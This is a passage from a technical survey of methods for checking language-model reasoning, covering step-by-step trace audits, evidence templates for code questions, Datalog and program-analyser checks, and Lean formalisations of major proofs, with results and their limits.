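A COMPUTE step contains an assignment that software can execute, along with the claimed result. A DEDUCE step names an inference schema, such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B) or transitivity (from x = y and y = z, infer x = z). A schema called "direct deduction" covers inferences that fit none of the others.

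| What the system checks | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Required fields, and references only to earlier steps | Software |
| Calculations | Software |
| Constraints written as expressions | Software |
| Constraints in ordinary language | LLM judge |
| Assumptions and deductions | LLM judge |
| Whether the conclusion follows from the claims | LLM judge |

Suppose that a robot starts at [3, 4], facing west, and must never enter the square [2, 3]. The second coordinate increases towards the north. In simplified notation, a plan to move forward, turn left and move forward again looks like this:

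```
constraint (every step): position != [2, 3]
step_1 COMPUTE position = [position[0] - 1, position[1]]
       result: [2, 4]
step_2 DEDUCE  a left turn from west means facing south
step_3 COMPUTE position = [position[0], position[1] - 1]
       result: [2, 3]
```

Software confirms both calculations and finds that step 3 breaks the constraint. The error report identifies the step, so the model can revise the end of the plan and keep the rest.

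Now suppose step 2 wrongly says the robot faces north. Step 3 then adds 1 to the second coordinate and gives [2, 5]. Every software check passes because the calculation is correct and the position is allowed, but the robot would actually enter the forbidden square. Only the LLM judge can catch the mistake, when it evaluates step 2.

### VeryTrace's results and overhead

The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also did the translating and judging. In Chain-of-Verification, one of the rival methods, a model writes questions to check its own draft. In the planning tasks, a robot navigates a grid, and CLUTRR questions are about how people in a story are related.

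| Test | Prose | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| CLUTRR | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

The gain on planning is large and was measured over 300 trials. On the AIME, VeryTrace solved only two more of the 30 problems than prose reasoning did. On CLUTRR, it matched Chain-of-Verification, probably because stories about families involve little calculation. Software could handle 80.7% of the calculation checks on the AIME but only 2.8% on CLUTRR.

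Llama-3.3-70B improved from 3.3% to 26.7% on the AIME and from 8.7% to 36.3% on planning. Some of the improvement may come from the feedback of the stronger Qwen model, which translated and judged Llama's reasoning.

The software checks account for only a small part of the planning gain over prose. The rest came from other parts of the system, such as the separate list of constraints, the step-by-step review and the chance to revise. When Zhong and colleagues had the LLM judge do the checks instead of the software, the success rate averaged 86.7%, compared with 90.3% for the full system in the same experiment. The software helped more on the medium and large grids, where the plans are longer, while the judge alone did slightly better on the small ones.

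The researchers also tested the checker by itself on solutions to school maths problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. A trace that passes is much more likely to be sound, but the checker does not guarantee this the way a solver guarantees an entailment.

VeryTrace also needs far more computation than a single chain of thought. Each round extracts the context again, translates the whole trace and calls the judge. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the prompts call for the smallest possible steps so that errors are easier to locate. Zhong and colleagues name the computation needed for very long traces as a main limitation.

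### The work of writing audits, and what they miss

Semi-structured traces require someone to design a vocabulary for each kind of task. Cohen and Cohen wrote a separate program for each of their 23 tasks and had to decide, for example, whether `sport_for` should return one sport or a list. The audits are also task-specific, since "one evaluation per rule" makes sense for CURB-65 but not for body mass index, which has no rules to count. VeryTrace avoids most of this work by using general step types, but it leaves more of the checking to a language model.

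Even a well-designed audit shows only that a trace followed the procedure. The audit for CURB-65 counts the rules but doesn't test the urea threshold that the model applied. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's calculators and classed the urea threshold for CURB-65 as one of them. In a calculator for long-term illnesses, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient received points for it. A trace with the same fault could evaluate every rule, add the points correctly, pass both kinds of structured audit and match the answer key.

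*EngTrace* tests this weakness with a solution altered to misstate a rule but keep the numbers that the correct rule would give. The solution passed every deterministic check, and only some of the LLM judges detected the false rule.

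## Structured evidence for answers about program code

An audit of a medical trace can't show whether the model used the right urea threshold, because the threshold comes from outside the trace. For questions about software, the code needed to check the answer is usually available. Researchers at Meta had agents fill in a form that requires evidence from the code for every claim. An earlier study at Google translated an agent's explanation into logical facts and tested them with a separate program.

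### Guessing from names

The agents in these studies are language models that can search and read a project's files before they answer. They may have to determine whether two patches (sets of code changes) behave alike, which lines cause a failure, or what a function does. Running the project's tests would settle many of these questions, but that requires first installing the project and everything it depends on, which takes a lot of resources when a developer has thousands of patches to judge.

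Agents that can't run the code often guess what a function does from its name. Programmers choose names to describe behaviour, so the guess is usually right, and looking up the definition takes an extra step. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models summarised code much less well when its names were made meaningless but its structure was unchanged. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, also tried misleading names, which often shifted the models' answers towards what the names suggested. The problem persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or fine-tuned the models.

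### Meta's template

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, put a template in the agent's prompt and call the method semi-formal reasoning. To compare two patches, the agent has to fill in five parts:

1. The definition. Two patches are equivalent if every test in the project gives the same result with both.
2. The premises. The agent describes what each patch changes and what the tests check.
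3. The claims. For each relevant test, the agent traces the path through the code and predicts whether the test will pass with each patch.
4. The counterexample. The agent names a test whose results differ, or argues that there is none.
5. The conclusion. The agent applies the definition to its claims.

The definition narrows the question because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same on every input. Patches that are equivalent under this definition may still behave differently on inputs that no test covers.

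Other tasks have their own templates. To locate a fault, the agent must support each suspected location with a claim about where the code departs from what the test expects. To answer a question about code, it lists the functions it has read, with file and line numbers, and looks for evidence for the opposite answer. The agent writes the entries in ordinary English, and no software checks them.

### Two ways to print a year

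One comparison concerns Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Both patches are meant to print the last two digits of years before 1000. In shortened form, with `year` for the year of the date, they calculate:

```
Patch 1:  format(year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2:  '%02d' % (year % 100)
```

Python's built-in `format` function would turn 476 into "0476", and `[-2:]` would keep the last two characters, "76". Patch 2 divides 476 by 100 and takes the remainder, also 76. Without the template, the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent.

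With the template, it looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own function of that name. In shortened form, its argument was:

```
PREMISE         a test formats a date in the year 476
TRACE           line 340 of dateformat.py defines format(value, format_string)
                Python uses this function instead of the built-in one
                it expects a date, but Patch 1 passes it the number 476
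                a number has no "day", so Python raises an error
CLAIMS          the test fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2
COUNTEREXAMPLE  test_year_before_1000
CONCLUSION      not equivalent
```

A reader who doubts this can open the file at line 340.

### Accuracy with and without the template

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three tasks. The table compares results with and without the template for agents that could explore the code. Steps are averages per question, and the study gives no step counts for fault location.

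| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2 → 88.8 | 10 → 28 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Opus 4.5 | 87.0 → 93.0 | 20 → 38 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 → 91.5 | 21 → 43 |
| Locating 90 bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3 → 47.8 | – |
| Locating 90 bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 → 30.0 | – |
| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3 → 87.0 | 11 → 20 |
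| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 18 → 25 |

The evidence is strongest for comparing patches. On the 200 patches, a single call to Opus that included the full text of the changed files scored 87.5%, and Opus did no better when it explored the project without the template. However, the template roughly doubled or tripled the number of steps, and no agent without it ran for that long, so some of the template's gain may come from the extra reading.

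On the difficult pairs, the template helped mostly by stopping the agent from reporting differences that didn't exist, so the Django case isn't typical of the gain. The published percentages imply that 100 of these pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. The template added 15 correct answers on the equivalent pairs and three on the others.

For fault location, an answer counts as correct if the agent's first five guesses cover every place that the developers changed to fix the bug. With the template, Opus located four more bugs and Sonnet one fewer. The template helped Opus with a bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, where a function called itself endlessly. The agent blamed that function when it worked without the template, but with the template it traced the earlier steps and found the line that had put a faulty entry in a table.

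The code questions come from *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), whose marking schemes took an average of 12 person-hours per question. There are only 15 questions, so Opus's gain equals full marks on little more than one of them. Two language models marked the answers.

### Complete forms and wrong answers

One of these questions is whether a program needs its check for a missing build directory. Opus traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory setting could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. The answer was wrong because code that runs later already handles that case, and Opus hadn't followed the path that far. The form can make such a wrong answer more convincing, because a reader who looks up the five functions will find that Opus described them accurately.

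Even with the template, Opus sometimes assumed what a function did instead of tracing it on the 200 patches. When the source of an outside library wasn't available, it guessed what a function did from its name. In other cases, it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Ugare and Chandra report these errors in their own analysis, and they contradict the paper's claim that the template prevents an agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims.

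The template also steers the model toward the code that a test visibly uses. In one bug, the test called a parser for data files, but the fault was in a separate class that held the parser's settings, and the model consistently overlooked that class.

An outside test found little benefit from the template alone. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a patch would pass its tests, without showing them a correct patch for comparison. On 128 patches, all four scored slightly lower with Meta's template than without it (Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 68.8% with it and 69.5% without). On 200 harder cases, all four scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher with it. These were single runs, so the differences may be chance. The task was also harder than Meta's.

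He's team then used software to enforce a revised template. The software stores each entry, shows the model what is still missing, and rejects a verdict that contradicts the recorded test outcomes or lacks a required citation. On the 128 patches, this raised the accuracy of the open model GLM-5 from 53.1% with Meta's template to 63.0%. The researchers claim no effect for Opus 4.8.

The software checks that a cited file and line exist, but not that the code there supports the claim. An agent could cite line 340 of `dateformat.py`, describe the function there incorrectly, and still pass the check.

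### Google's translation into facts

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to check the inference itself in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*. As in VeriCoT, a model first answers in prose, and the system then formalises the explanation. It does this in Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules, and an engine called Soufflé works out what follows from them.

One task was to explain errors in which a program reads a variable before anything has given it a value. An explanation might become these facts, simplified here, with a file and line number in each:

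```
uninitialized("total", "bill.cc", 4).
flow("total", "bill.cc", 4, "price", "bill.cc", 9).
uses("price", "bill.cc", 9).
```

The facts are that `total` has no value at line 4, its content passes to `price` at line 9, and the program uses `price` there. Soufflé checks whether they meet a condition the researchers wrote in advance: a variable has no value, its content flows to a second variable, and the program uses the second variable. Without the `flow` fact, the explanation has a gap and the check fails.

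The full design has two requirements, with an arrow for "implies":

code → agent's claims

agent's claims → condition

Soufflé tests only whether the claims imply the condition. Testing whether the code supports the claims would require a program analysis tool such as CodeQL to extract facts from the code for comparison. Sistla and colleagues leave this to future work. In their experiments a language model wrote all the facts, so the checker could accept a false fact about line 9.

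### What the checker validated and caught

The researchers ran an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash five times on each of 20 uninitialised-variable errors. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker validated 18 of these after one attempt at writing the facts and 36 after the researchers combined the facts from five attempts. The 36 covered 13 of the 20 errors. The checker validated none of the other 12 explanations, so its precision was 100%. Its recall was 41% (36 of 88).

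Most of the rejected valid explanations failed because the model had left out facts that were in its own prose. Combining several attempts fills such gaps, but an invented `flow` fact in any of the five attempts could complete a false chain. The condition requires only that a suitable chain of facts exists, so an extra fact can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. The task was also relatively easy, because the agent received a record of the failed run and knew that an error had occurred.

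In the second task, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. Sistla and colleagues picked the 20 problems by hand and chose 15 of them because the researchers' set of Datalog facts could express everything relevant.

| Correct answer | Agent's answer | Checker's answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
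| Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |

The checker confirmed nine correct answers and caught six of the agent's eight mistakes, but it labelled 17 of the 20 pairs "not equivalent". A rule that always gave this label would have caught the same six mistakes and missed the same two. The checker did better than this rule only on the three equivalent pairs it recognised.

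The checker is cautious because it treats functions with different names as doing different things unless the facts describe what they do inside. In one problem, the agent took `has_value()` to be the exact opposite of `IsEmpty()`, citing common programming conventions. The checker rejected this because the names differ, and the two functions did behave differently.

The same caution produces false alarms. The checker rejected a pair in which a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements, because the facts recorded the conditions differently. In another pair, the agent never retrieved the body of a function called `value`, so both the agent and the checker wrongly answered "not equivalent".

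The Django patches show how the two designs differ. Google's checker would probably reject them too, because one calls `format` and the other uses a remainder. But it would also reject them if `format` were the built-in function, even though both would then print the same digits. Meta's template led the agent to the definition of `format`, which decides the question and which a reader can look up. However, only a person or another model can tell whether the trace is right. Google's design has an independent checker, but it tests only the logic of the claims and never reads the code.

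### Giving the code itself to an analyser

A later system, EVIDENT, does use a code analyser. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied it to automatic warnings about possible bugs in Android drivers. Many of these warnings are false alarms. A model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the conditions under which the suspect code runs. The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then calculates which values could occur and whether the reported error is possible. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules the error out.

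One warning concerned a driver that could write past the end of a 16-entry list. The driver rejects any input above 16, but it checks the input as a 64-bit number and later cuts it down to 32 bits. The negative number −(2³² − 17) therefore passes the check and then becomes 17. Human reviewers and an earlier model-based filter had both overlooked this bug.

A model could make the same mistake in the harness by limiting the input to values from 0 to 16. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the driver has one. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness allow every value of the input's type and checks that the harness covers the path described in the warning.

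The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. Systems that let the same model make the final decision were 2.0 to 5.5 points more accurate overall because they dismissed more false alarms, but they also dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs. Because the test included only 40 bugs, EVIDENT's true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The checks on the harness cover known kinds of mistake and can't prove that it preserves every dangerous input.

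## Mathematical proofs checked by a proof assistant

EVIDENT's guarantee covers only the harness that a model wrote to stand in for a real driver. Pure mathematics avoids this problem because a proof assistant can represent the definitions, the theorem and the whole argument in one notation and check every step down to the axioms. In 2026, teams of agents used the proof assistant Lean to formalise two of the most demanding proofs in mathematics. Lean checks that a formal theorem follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem states what people meant.

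### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 5, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. To prove a statement, an author constructs an expression, or term, of that type. In this short theorem, P and Q stand for any two statements:

```
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop)
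    (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The second line assumes `h`, a proof of "P and Q", and gives the statement to prove after the colon. A proof of an "and" statement is a pair containing a proof of each half, so the last line swaps the halves of `h`. The kernel, Lean's small core program, computes the pair's type as Q ∧ P and accepts it. If the last line were `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the type would be P ∧ Q and Lean would reject the proof.

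People rarely write the terms of a long proof by hand. Instead they use tactics, which are commands that construct the terms, for instance by simplifying an equation. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the resulting term. People can also fill a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, in which case Lean accepts the proof provisionally and reports the gap.

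Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Mathlib had 2.5 million lines by October 2026.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

A proof written for people leaves out steps that readers can fill in, but a proof assistant needs all of them. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses one program to write the outline and another to fill in the details. It uses Isabelle, a proof assistant with a powerful tool for finding short proofs, and takes its problems from miniF2F, a set of school competition problems with formal statements already written.

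1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in prose.
2. OpenAI's Codex, prompted with three examples, turns the draft into a formal outline. Each step is a precise claim with a gap in place of its proof.
3. An automated prover tries to fill the gaps. If it fills them all, Isabelle checks the complete proof.

One problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. In simplified notation, the outline looks like this:

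```
step 1:  0 ≤ (a - 5/28)^2              [gap]
step 2:  0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28     [gap, uses step 1]
goal:    10*a ≤ 28*a^2 + 1             [gap, uses step 2]
```

Step 1 is true because a square is never negative. Expanding it and multiplying by 28 gives step 2, and the goal follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The choice of 5/28 came from the draft, and all three gaps are routine algebra.

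The automated prover solved 20.9% of the 244 test problems by itself, 39.3% with outlines based on human drafts, and 38.9% with outlines based on drafts by Google's Minerva model. The system still solved 34.0% when Codex wrote outlines without a draft, so most of the gain came from the outlines. Codex also had 100 attempts at each problem, so the full system had many more chances than the prover alone.

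### Hilbert's recursive search

When a proof outline has only one level, a single hard gap can make the whole attempt fail. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) breaks such gaps down further. It pairs a general model, the reasoner, with a smaller model trained to write Lean, the prover. General models are better at mathematics but have trouble writing complete formal proofs, as the small model in the PRoSFI experiments did. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 49.1% of miniF2F when it wrote the Lean proofs directly, even with 16,384 attempts per problem.

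Given a formal statement, Hilbert works as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts. If Lean accepts one, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the reasoner looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean outline, with `sorry` in each gap.
3. The reasoner restates each gap as a separate theorem, or subgoal. Lean checks that the subgoals together would prove the original statement.
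4. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal.
5. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. If it isn't, the reasoner revises the outline. If it is, the reasoner tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages to correct mistakes.
6. Any subgoal still without a proof goes back to step 2, up to five levels deep.

The reasoner's judgement in step 5 can be wrong without making the result unsound. A false subgoal wastes time, but the search can't finish until Lean has accepted a proof of every subgoal.

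The table shows the percentage of problems solved on miniF2F and on PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems. The first row gives the best published results for the prover alone, with up to 1,024 attempts on miniF2F and 184 on a slightly smaller version of PutnamBench.

| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone | 92.6 | 13.4 |
| Hilbert, with GPT-OSS-120B as reasoner | 90.8 | 13.3 |
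| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoner | 99.2 | 70.0 |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the reasoner, Hilbert did no better than the prover alone, so splitting a proof into lemmas helps only if the reasoner can split it well. Varambally and colleagues also cite a study in which human graders judged, from prose proofs, that general models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench. In 2025, models still seemed able to solve some problems in prose that they could not prove formally.

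The search also used a lot of compute. On miniF2F, problems that needed an outline took an average of 548 calls to the reasoner and 391 to the prover, or about 3.6 million tokens. The hardest took over 20 million.

Newer systems compete on harder problems. A prover from the company Axiom Math leads the Lean project's public leaderboard, which launched in June 2026, with 264 problems solved.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

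Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, and Anthropic released it that September. It has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib.

The agents followed a later, simplified account of Wiles's argument. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a type of highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a kind known not to exist.

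Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026) helped to build. Prove2Me keeps every statement in a single network that records which theorems depend on which. An agent could prove a theorem from unproved lemmas while other agents worked on those lemmas.

The only mathematics people wrote was the goal, a single line of Lean. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as soon finishing one of Barry Mazur's theorems.

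Before the agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually reviewed whether it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. A second agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The mistake couldn't have made the final theorem false, but agents could have worked for days on an impossible proof.

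The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks Claude's formalisation reveals nothing about mathematics itself. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades, so the achievement was in formalising it.

### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

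A larger project did change the mathematical record. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem states that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long.

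Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines. People seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and says the agents started from a blueprint.

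Most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in the 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem.

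Lean requires a proof of each claim, including plausible ones that a human reader might accept without one. This makes formalisation good at finding flawed steps, even in arguments that experts have used for decades.

### When the formal theorem is the wrong one

Small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics can change what a statement means. Take the rule that subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing. A natural first attempt in Lean is:

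```
a - b + b = a
```

If a and b are natural numbers, this is false. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. The statement is well formed, but nobody can prove it. It becomes provable once the author adds the assumption that b is at most a:

```
theorem undo (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
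```

Varambally and colleagues list this behaviour of subtraction among the common faults in Hilbert's subgoals. It does little harm in a subgoal, because the proof attempt fails and someone may look for the reason.

The same feature is more dangerous when it makes a claim too easy to prove. Suppose a model has to show that a bank account is never overdrawn, and formalises this with natural numbers as `balance - withdrawal ≥ 0`. The statement is true even if a customer with £30 withdraws £50, because Lean calculates 30 − 50 as 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the account is never overdrawn.

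Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect:

```
theorem empty_claim (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 1 = 2 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` finds the contradiction between the two assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to any number. In a long theorem with a dozen assumptions, such a conflict can be hard to see. One way to rule it out is to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions.

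In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false when all three numbers are zero, though it looks right. Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) prints the version that the agents proved, which requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

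### How often the statements are wrong

There is little systematic data on faulty statements in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues corrected "numerous errors" in miniF2F but tested on the original statements to keep their results comparable with earlier work. A solved problem in that set may therefore be easier than its author intended, and an unsolved one may be impossible.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers with AI-generated proofs. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard reports that about 38, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In these cases the code omits the main theorem rather than misstating it, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Nobody has yet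 systematically compared the other Lean statements with the papers, although Buzzard sees no reason to expect mismatches.

Even when the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof and the prose proof may be different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is correct, but it isn't evidence that every step in the paper is sound.

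Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore do it for every possible text, but the proof doesn't show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

### Reviewing definitions and axioms

A reader can trust the Fermat proof without checking 13 million lines, because the final statement uses only basic arithmetic from Mathlib. A mistake in one of the agents' own definitions therefore can't change what the statement means. The team also derived Mathlib's existing version of the theorem from theirs in Lean.

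Anthropic first recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside Prove2Me, because the platform had checked each one separately. The team then built everything as one project, with a test that would fail if the proof contained `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. The axiom check matters because an author can add any statement as an axiom, including the one to be proved. Some tactics also add axioms. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that `native_decide` appears as an extra axiom because its results depend on the compiler as well as the kernel.

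Finally, the team ran Comparator, a tool that the Lean project launched in June 2026. It confirmed that the theorem was identical to one in a short reference file that uses only Mathlib, then rechecked the entire proof.

Comparator needs a reference statement that somebody has already verified, which is harder to provide for the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard estimates that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

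He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list were missing a sporadic group, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But an overly broad definition wouldn't prevent a proof. For example, if a mistake made every finite group count as sporadic, the classification would be trivial to prove.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain definitions. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

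The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. It passed because Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still useful if users keep it up to date. Paulson (2026) is more sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

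Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler could still affect it, so the developers also made a version in another language. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not seen an agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

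### Planning in prose

A proof assistant constrains only the finished proof, so the agents in the Fermat project didn't have to follow a grammar or a fixed list of steps while planning. They did much of their planning in ordinary language mixed with formulas. They guessed, tried examples and abandoned ideas that didn't work. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned argument after learning from another agent that a claim it relied on was false.

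The agents didn't need to know in advance which published argument they would use, because Lean accepts any valid proof. After they had proved the part of Mazur's work they needed in Lean, a human reviewer noticed that the proof didn't follow the argument most people cite. An agent then reread the statements and found that it used an earlier argument by Mazur, from 1977.

This freedom also makes it less important whether the written reasoning is faithful. A theorem is proved once the kernel accepts the proof, whether the model worked it out, remembered it or found it by luck.

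### What formal proof still costs

Stating a theorem in Lean requires a library that defines the theorem's terms. Buzzard notes that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Libraries are growing quickly, though. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a reusable library of 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

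AI agents have sharply reduced the human labour needed to formalise proofs. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise it and three related theorems in about seven months. Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's resources. Researchers at Anthropic formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

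The largest proofs still need a lot of computing. The Fermat agents generated about six billion tokens. When Buzzard tried to compile the result, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. A full build on a similar machine takes almost six hours. De Moura warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels won't work for the largest libraries.

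The proofs are also hard to read and maintain. Anthropic released the Fermat code without comments, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of one in another file. Updating to a newer version of Lean meant individually repairing 5,672 files, or 19% of the total. Many of the intermediate theorems are narrower than their names suggest. Asher found that some apply only to Frey curves, so mathematicians who need the general versions can't reuse them without changes.

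## Typed steps and outside checks for agents that call tools

An agent can safely try again when Lean rejects a proof, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken refund or message. It therefore helps to check such actions before they happen. Forethought moves much of the agent's reasoning into a program of small, checked steps. interwhen checks the model's progress without restricting how it reasons, and Cedar checks only the action.

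### Valid calls that are still wrong

A tool call contains the name of a function and its arguments. Software runs the function and adds the result to the model's text. A call might look like this:

```
{"name": "cancel_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "refund_target": "gift card"}}
```

Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types. Constrained decoding can force a model to follow the schema, but the schema specifies only the form of the call. If a customer wants to cancel order A71, a call that cancels a different order can still fit the schema. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore scores valid structure and correct content separately.

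A valid call can also use the wrong function. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gives the example of a model that picks `send_sms` when the user asked for an email. In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a model that had to add several tax documents stopped before the last ones. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that omissions like this made up 73% of the tool-selection errors made by one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

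Agents also call tools in the wrong order. In *CostBench* (2025), the most common failed calls were to tools whose inputs didn't exist yet, as when an agent called the second step of a location search before the first. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), models are fairly good at choosing a single function but do much worse when they have to track information over several turns.

### Forethought's program of small steps

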